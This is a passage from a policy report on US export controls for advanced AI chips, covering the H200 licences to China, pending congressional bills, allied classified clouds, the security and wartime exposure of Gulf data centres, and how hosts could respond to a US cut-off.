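The rules are far stricter for military users in countries that the US government regards as hostile. Section 744.21 restricts many less powerful goods if they are for the armed forces, national police or military contractors of China and several other countries. Section 744.22 covers every item under American export rules, even an ordinary laptop, if it is for their military-intelligence agencies. BIS normally refuses licences for these exports. An advanced GPU for the PLA would already need a licence as an export to China, so these sections matter more for the ordinary servers, network cards and software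 used with it.

Export law can also apply inside the United States, where giving a foreign employee controlled technology, such as detailed chip designs, counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. In 2022 and 2023, BIS exempted deemed exports from its main licence requirement for advanced-chip technology, although sharing it with citizens of a few heavily sanctioned countries may still require a licence. BIS's summary of the November rule does not mention this exemption.

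This rule would not restrict most users in a sensitive facility. An allied officer who sends questions to a model on an H100 doesn't receive the technology for making the chip, though an engineer who gets Nvidia's or Google's unpublished design files might. IL6 requires everyone with access to be an American citizen, which is much stricter than the export rules.

### The H200 licences

While BIS was preparing to limit rentals, it was approving direct sales to China. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. On 15 January 2026, BIS published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, under which it would consider each application on its merits instead of presuming that it should refuse. The policy applied to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory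 bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which included the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs or Google's newest TPUs.

Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, a company could ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it had shipped to customers for use in the United States, and its sales to China could not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer also had to prevent unauthorised remote use. President Trump tied his approval to a 25 per cent fee for the government, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026).

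By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for export, according to licensing records that Representative Brian Mast released in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tencent could buy 150,000 of these and Alibaba 75,000. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped under the licences by 11 May, largely because Beijing was holding up the purchases. Deliveries began in August, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

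These approvals are hard to reconcile with the strict limit on rentals. The US government had been willing to let China own more than 1,000 times as many chips as the 758 that would require a licence for remote use. Both policies let the government examine large deals, but a rented GPU in Malaysia is easier to take back than an H200 in Shanghai, because the data centre can end the customer's access.

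The review standard is also odd. BIS will normally refuse to let a Chinese company buy a Blackwell GPU, but will consider on its merits an application to rent the same company a large Blackwell cluster. It could still refuse, especially if the company would use more than half of the data centre, but the rule does not say what would justify approval.

### The AI Overwatch and Match Acts

Congress may soon take some of these decisions away from the Commerce Department. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Representative Mast's AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2. As introduced, the bill would require the department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip sales to China, as already happens with major arms sales. Congress could then block the licence by passing a joint resolution, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports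 to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

Supporters of President Trump objected that this would give Congress a veto over his policy. David Sacks, then his adviser on AI, endorsed the objection, and Mast called it lobbying by Nvidia. The objection overstates the original bill's effect, because a president can veto a joint resolution and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. The notice would still give opponents of a sale time to publicize it.

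The later version goes further and bans some sales outright. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that this version would block chips at Blackwell's level for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The final text should resolve this discrepancy once Congress releases it. H200s might escape the ban, since they are a generation older than Blackwell.

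The White House added language on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If enacted, that language could settle most of the doubts about BIS's power to control rentals. The bill is in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, so it too was still awaiting a final vote as of 4 December.

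The package also includes the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. It would direct American officials to negotiate with allies to stop sales of certain equipment to China, and then impose American controls on foreign companies if necessary. It would affect firms such as ASML of the Netherlands, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines already in China with a requirement to get American permission.

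### Whether to sell to China

The best argument for selling chips to China is that export controls encourage it to build a competing industry. A former congressman made this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He points to commercial satellites, which Congress put under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, which they advertised as free of American restrictions. He fears the same result for AI chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

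Sales abroad also pay for research in the United States. If Chinese developers build their software around Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to improve Huawei's. Licensed sales may also help security, because American officials can set conditions on them but have no control over chips made in China.

Opponents reply that advanced chips are what China lacks. Its factories can't yet make enough of them, and a GPU bought for a chatbot can also help design weapons or find flaws in an adversary's software. PLA units asked for Nvidia chips by name even when American law banned their sale. Licences for private companies are only a partial safeguard, because Lau and colleagues report that the approved buyers and server assemblers included firms tied to blacklisted companies or to military suppliers.

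The satellite example is an imperfect guide to chips because European companies already had the skills and factories to build satellites without American parts, while Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and can't buy the newest chipmaking machines. Beijing also has its own reasons to buy from Huawei. It told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips and left H200s waiting in Hong Kong after Washington had approved them. If Washington had lifted its controls, American chipmakers would therefore not have regained much of the government market, although they might have won more orders from private companies.

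The case for refusing to sell advanced chips to China depends largely on how long the shortage of Chinese chips lasts. Refusing costs American companies money and gains little if Huawei can soon make enough good accelerators, but if that takes several years, each large shipment gives China computing power it could not easily get elsewhere. Epoch AI's memory forecasts and the Council on Foreign Relations' estimate of Chinese production both suggest the shortage will last until at least 2028, which favours keeping the best chips back for now. The Match Act is also important, because the supply of chipmaking equipment will largely determine when the shortage ends.

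## American chips on foreign soil: allied secret clouds and Gulf data centres

Once an American chip is legally in another country, its security depends largely on who owns the building, who runs the machines and what the host government might do with them. Australia and several NATO members are moving secret military data onto clouds from Amazon and Google. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building far larger sites, mainly for commercial AI, through companies close to their rulers.

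### Australia's Top Secret cloud

In July 2024 Australia announced that AWS would build a Top Secret cloud for its defence and intelligence agencies. The government will spend at least A$2 billion (about US$1.3 billion) over ten years, according to *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence* (Prime Minister of Australia). It wants its agencies to share and analyse secret data faster, and to work more closely with American forces.

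Greene (2024) reports that a local AWS subsidiary will run three data centres in secret locations, which should be operating by 2027. Brookes, in *AWS to build govt's $2bn Top Secret cloud*, says AWS facilities will hold the data, so Amazon probably owns or leases the buildings. The Australian government insists it will have complete sovereignty over the cloud. That may be true of the data, but the country's security agencies used to manage their own data centres, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warned that the change would expose the country to new vulnerabilities.

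The announcement promised AI but did not name any accelerators. If Australia spent all US$1.3 billion on accelerators, at the $77,000 to $96,000 each implied by Amazon's American plan, it would get about 14,000 to 17,000. The real number is probably far lower, because storage, ordinary processors and ten years of security-cleared staff will use up much of the money.

### Google's and Amazon's clouds for NATO members

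Germany has kept more control over its site. In 2025 BWI, the state-owned company that runs the German armed forces' computers, chose Google's air-gapped cloud, which it planned to install in its own data centres by the end of 2027. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for the same product in September 2025, and a NATO agency ordered it in November for a training and analysis centre in Poland. Google's air-gapped racks come with GPUs, but the customers did not say in their announcements which ones or how many.

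In September 2026 Amazon became the first of the largest cloud companies to win approval for data marked NATO Restricted, according to ITPro's *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*. Spain's cryptographic authority did the assessment, and NATO members can now use any of the 15 AWS regions on allied territory. NATO Restricted is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, so this approval is much less demanding than approval for a Top Secret cloud and does not require an air gap.

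Japan may be the next ally to store classified data with American cloud providers. The Lowy Institute's *What Japan can learn from Australia’s cloud sovereignty lead* cites reports that the Japanese defence ministry plans to start moving such data in fiscal year 2027. Each branch of the Japanese military now keeps its classified data on separate offline systems, which are hard to attack from outside but hard to search together.

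### The licences for G42 and Humain

The UAE-US AI Campus, announced during President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, is supposed to reach five gigawatts, nearly four times the capacity Amazon plans for the American government. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners.

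In 2025 Washington approved G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, each company's 35,000 would need 70 to 88 megawatts, or 140 to 175 megawatts if "GB300" here means a unit with two GPUs. Both totals are below the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE.

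The UAE's position improved greatly on 10 July 2026, when BIS published a rule that lets certain buyers there receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists three groups:

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence-free access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, with no end date |
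| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Until 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes, with no end date |

Everyone else in the country still needs a licence, including state-owned companies and government contractors that are not on the list. G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to BIS to keep their status. The rule does not specify whether this requires moving their headquarters, finding an American parent or changing their shareholders. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep the status than to restructure the companies.

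Most surprisingly, the privilege extends to the UAE's own agencies. The Emirati armed forces can buy and keep advanced chips without a licence, while a ministry in Singapore has needed one since November. BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help in the war with Iran and its export controls. The UAE had also promised to match its domestic AI spending with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*.

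Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment as the UAE. Humain depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user, and Park warned that it "may be ephemeral". She thought the UAE's closer defence ties and clearer record of compliance helped explain the difference. Humain's plans go far beyond what has been approved. In November 2025 it announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI and for Amazon to supply and manage up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh.

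### Progress in the UAE by late 2026

In January 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, expected the first shipment within two months, mainly from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras, an American maker of unusually large AI chips. He planned to add 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter after that, Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports. On 9 May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that the first chips had arrived and that the first 200 megawatts would be running "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). In September, those 200 megawatts were still due to open before the end of the year, well behind Peng's schedule.

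OpenAI, the campus's best-known customer, was expected to take about a fifth of the five gigawatts but had not signed a lease by mid-September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. OpenAI said it was making good progress with the UAE.

### What the security conditions protect against

American export licences are confidential, so the exact conditions on G42 and Humain are not public. Peng said G42 already had safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the UAE's data centres. Five kinds of condition are especially relevant to a site like this, and they do not all address the same threats.

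| Condition | Theft of chips | Theft of model weights | Remote use by a third country | Seizure by the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American operator | Strong | Moderate | Strong | Early warning only |
| Vetted staff | Moderate | Moderate | Some | None |
| Separated networks | None | Strong against hackers | Moderate | None |
| Barred customers | None | Little | Strong, if the operator knows who they are | None |
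| Audits | Strong | Little | Moderate | None |

An American operator controls the administrators' accounts and is subject to American courts. It would quickly notice a large theft of chips, because 35,000 GPUs fill about 486 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks and each rack weighs more than a tonne. But G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is developing the site. A landlord normally controls the outer doors, the electricity and the cooling, so an American operator would depend on G42 for physical access.

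Vetting can exclude people with debts, criminal records or ties to a foreign intelligence service. It works less well against the host country's own service, which can put legal or personal pressure on a local employee who passed every check. The problem is unusually direct in Abu Dhabi, where the national security adviser also controls the company that leads the project. American employees would be harder to pressure, though they would still be subject to Emirati law.

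Separated networks keep the machines that hold model weights away from office computers and other customers. They can also limit how fast data leaves. A model that fills a terabyte would take about 13 minutes to copy over a link of 10 gigabits a second. Sending 10,000 users 100 tokens a second each, at about four bytes a token, takes only four megabytes a second. Copying the weights over an outgoing link limited to that speed would take almost three days and leave no capacity for users, so the operator should notice. Network limits don't stop someone from taking a drive out of the building.

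Barring certain customers is the main protection against remote use of the chips by China. The July rule explicitly leaves BIS's separate restrictions on users and uses in force, so G42's licence-free status doesn't exempt it from the November limit on renting chips to Chinese companies. Renting out about 1 per cent of 35,000 Blackwell GPUs would exceed that limit. G42 would still need to identify who is behind shell companies, and a permitted customer could pass its access to someone else.

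Audits can compare the chips on site with the delivery records, and location checks could detect whether chips are moved between visits. To find forbidden customers, auditors would also need billing records and logs of who used which machines. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but that officer monitors trade through one of the world's busiest shipping hubs and can't also monitor a gigawatt of computers. Auditors are unlikely to detect a theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place.

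None of these conditions would prevent the host from seizing the site. An American operator could delete the weights or cut the power before soldiers reached the racks, but the chips would still work afterwards, and the UAE could run freely available models on them. Protecting weights from a determined host state would require RAND's highest security level, which no commercial data centre has reached.

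The best protection against seizure is economic. The UAE has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, according to the Federal Register notice, and a seizure would put that money and all future chip deliveries at risk. Seizure is therefore unlikely while relations are good, but more plausible in a crisis, when the host might expect to lose the American technology anyway.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

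The 2026 war showed that the chips also need protection from a third country's weapons. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. Early on 1 March, drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that AWS urged customers to move their work out of the region immediately.

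AWS divides each region into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centres with separate power and equipment. A customer that keeps copies in two zones should be safe if one burns down. In April, however, a second zone in Bahrain failed and the whole region became unavailable, though most customers there had already moved.

On 15 September AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Customers who kept data only there lost it. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". It was still trying to recover resources in the other two Emirati zones and planned to replace the damaged equipment in the UAE, but gave no date for either country. The company has not said how many customers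 lost data or how many accelerators it lost.

Separate zones protect best against independent accidents. If each of two zones had a 1 per cent chance of destruction in a year, the chance of losing both would be 0.01 per cent. But an enemy that has hit one zone may aim at the next. If the second attack succeeds half the time, the chance of losing both rises to 0.5 per cent, 50 times as high.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahraini site because the site "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military", as quoted by EnterpriseAM. The claim is unverified, but relying on an American operator that also works for the Pentagon may make a data centre a more attractive target. The US Navy's Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, but American forces nearby were not enough to protect the site.

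Stargate UAE could be attacked too. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video threatening the site and claiming to show its location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran had already targeted.

### Harder buildings and copies abroad

Emirati officials have since reconsidered the whole campus. Four people told Reuters that the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site. Two people said the first phase should still go ahead, with changes to protect it from air attack. Officials were considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and they might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

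Spreading out the buildings makes it harder to destroy all of them, but it also makes it harder to train one very large model, and each new site needs guards, vetted technicians and visits from inspectors. Burying the servers gives only partial protection, because a data centre that uses a gigawatt of electricity gives off a gigawatt of heat, and much of the cooling and power equipment would have to stay above ground.

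Security consultants cited by EnterpriseAM said fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers cost $5 million to $20 million, and advanced security can account for up to 5 per cent of construction costs. For Stargate UAE, that would be at most $1.5 billion, even if the whole $30 billion counted as construction. Abu Dhabi can afford that, though air defences and tunnels could cost much more.

A damaged site also needs a backup elsewhere. A company like Amazon can move an ordinary customer's work to another continent, but a government can't easily move secret work abroad. Estonia keeps copies of its main databases in a Luxembourg data centre that local officials can't enter without Estonia's permission. The UAE has shown interest in such "digital embassies", though no Gulf state has one yet. Jesse Marks, who heads the consultancy Rihla, told EnterpriseAM that asking a country to host sensitive work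 it can't see is a big request.

A ministry can back up a large AI model's weights on a few drives, but it needs spare accelerators at a second site to run the model there. Australia's three data centres give it some protection if they are far enough apart and have the spare capacity to take over each other's work, but the government has not said whether they will meet these conditions.

### Whether the United States should export computing power to the Gulf

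Supporters of the exports argue that wealthy countries will build AI data centres with or without American help, and that Washington gains influence if they use American chips. Amos Hochstein, a former American energy envoy, made this case in Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). He said that the United States had "never been able to restrict technology" and that he would rather work with the UAE than with Spain, which he accused of putting Huawei equipment in its intelligence systems.

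In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters, and G42 has divested from Huawei. In May the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, described his country as "all in on American tech". The Gulf also has the energy and land that American companies struggle to get for data centres at home.

The threat that Gulf states will turn to Huawei if they can't buy American chips is weaker than it sounds, because Huawei can't yet make enough accelerators for China, let alone for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. American exports also haven't kept Chinese technology out of Saudi Arabia, where Huawei's cloud has operated since 2023. The UAE's promises don't cover every Emirati institution, and Park noted that state funds such as Mubadala still invest in China.

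Critics worry that the United States is putting strategically important chips where it can neither defend nor fully inspect them. The attacks in Bahrain and the UAE support the first concern. The Emirati plan to put military data inside mountains supports the second, since foreign inspectors would probably have trouble getting in. Some Democratic lawmakers have also asked whether the chip approvals were influenced by a $500 million deal in which an Abu Dhabi investment company bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

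The exports are easier to defend if the Gulf sites mostly run models other than the most sensitive ones to answer users' questions. If Iran destroyed such a site, the owner would lose expensive equipment and customers would have slower service for a while. Keeping an important project's only large cluster there, or the weights of a leading laboratory's best unreleased model, would be much riskier. Washington would keep most of its influence if it approved chips in stages and required proof of good security before each new delivery. It gave up some of that influence in the July rule, which granted Emirati agencies access with no end date.

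### What a host could do if Washington cut it off

Governments that host American chips worry about losing access to them. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had suspended services to the court. Washington's order to Anthropic in June 2026 gave allies another reason to worry, because the company kept foreigners from using two of its models by no longer serving them to anyone.

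Washington could stop new chips, spare parts and software updates from reaching an Australian or Emirati data centre, or order American companies to withdraw their staff. The effect would depend on how the host had set up its site. These measures would be easier than switching off the GPUs remotely, which no one has shown Washington can do.

Germany would be in a fairly good position because BWI owns its data centres and employs its own staff, and an air-gapped cloud should keep running for some time without Google's help. BWI would still need years to replace Google's software.

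Australia would depend more on the AWS subsidiary. Its local staff might want to keep working, but their parent company would have to obey American law. The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, can also require American companies to hand over data they control, even when it is stored abroad. Australia could protect itself by holding the encryption keys, training government staff to run the machines and negotiating a right to take over the sites. The contract's terms are not public, so it is unclear how much of this Australia has done. A serious break with Washington seems unlikely, and it would also damage the intelligence sharing that the cloud is meant to improve.

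The UAE has more money but is less certain of its chip supply. If G42 lost its status in April 2027, it would keep the chips it had already received but would need licences for more. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf can gain autonomy over time through open models, abundant energy and careful investment. Open models would protect it against the loss of an American AI service, but they would not replace Nvidia's chips, and AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approval. A host that fears a cut-off therefore has good reason to keep a large stock of spare parts, even though Washington may see a growing stockpile as a sign that the host is preparing for a break with the United States.
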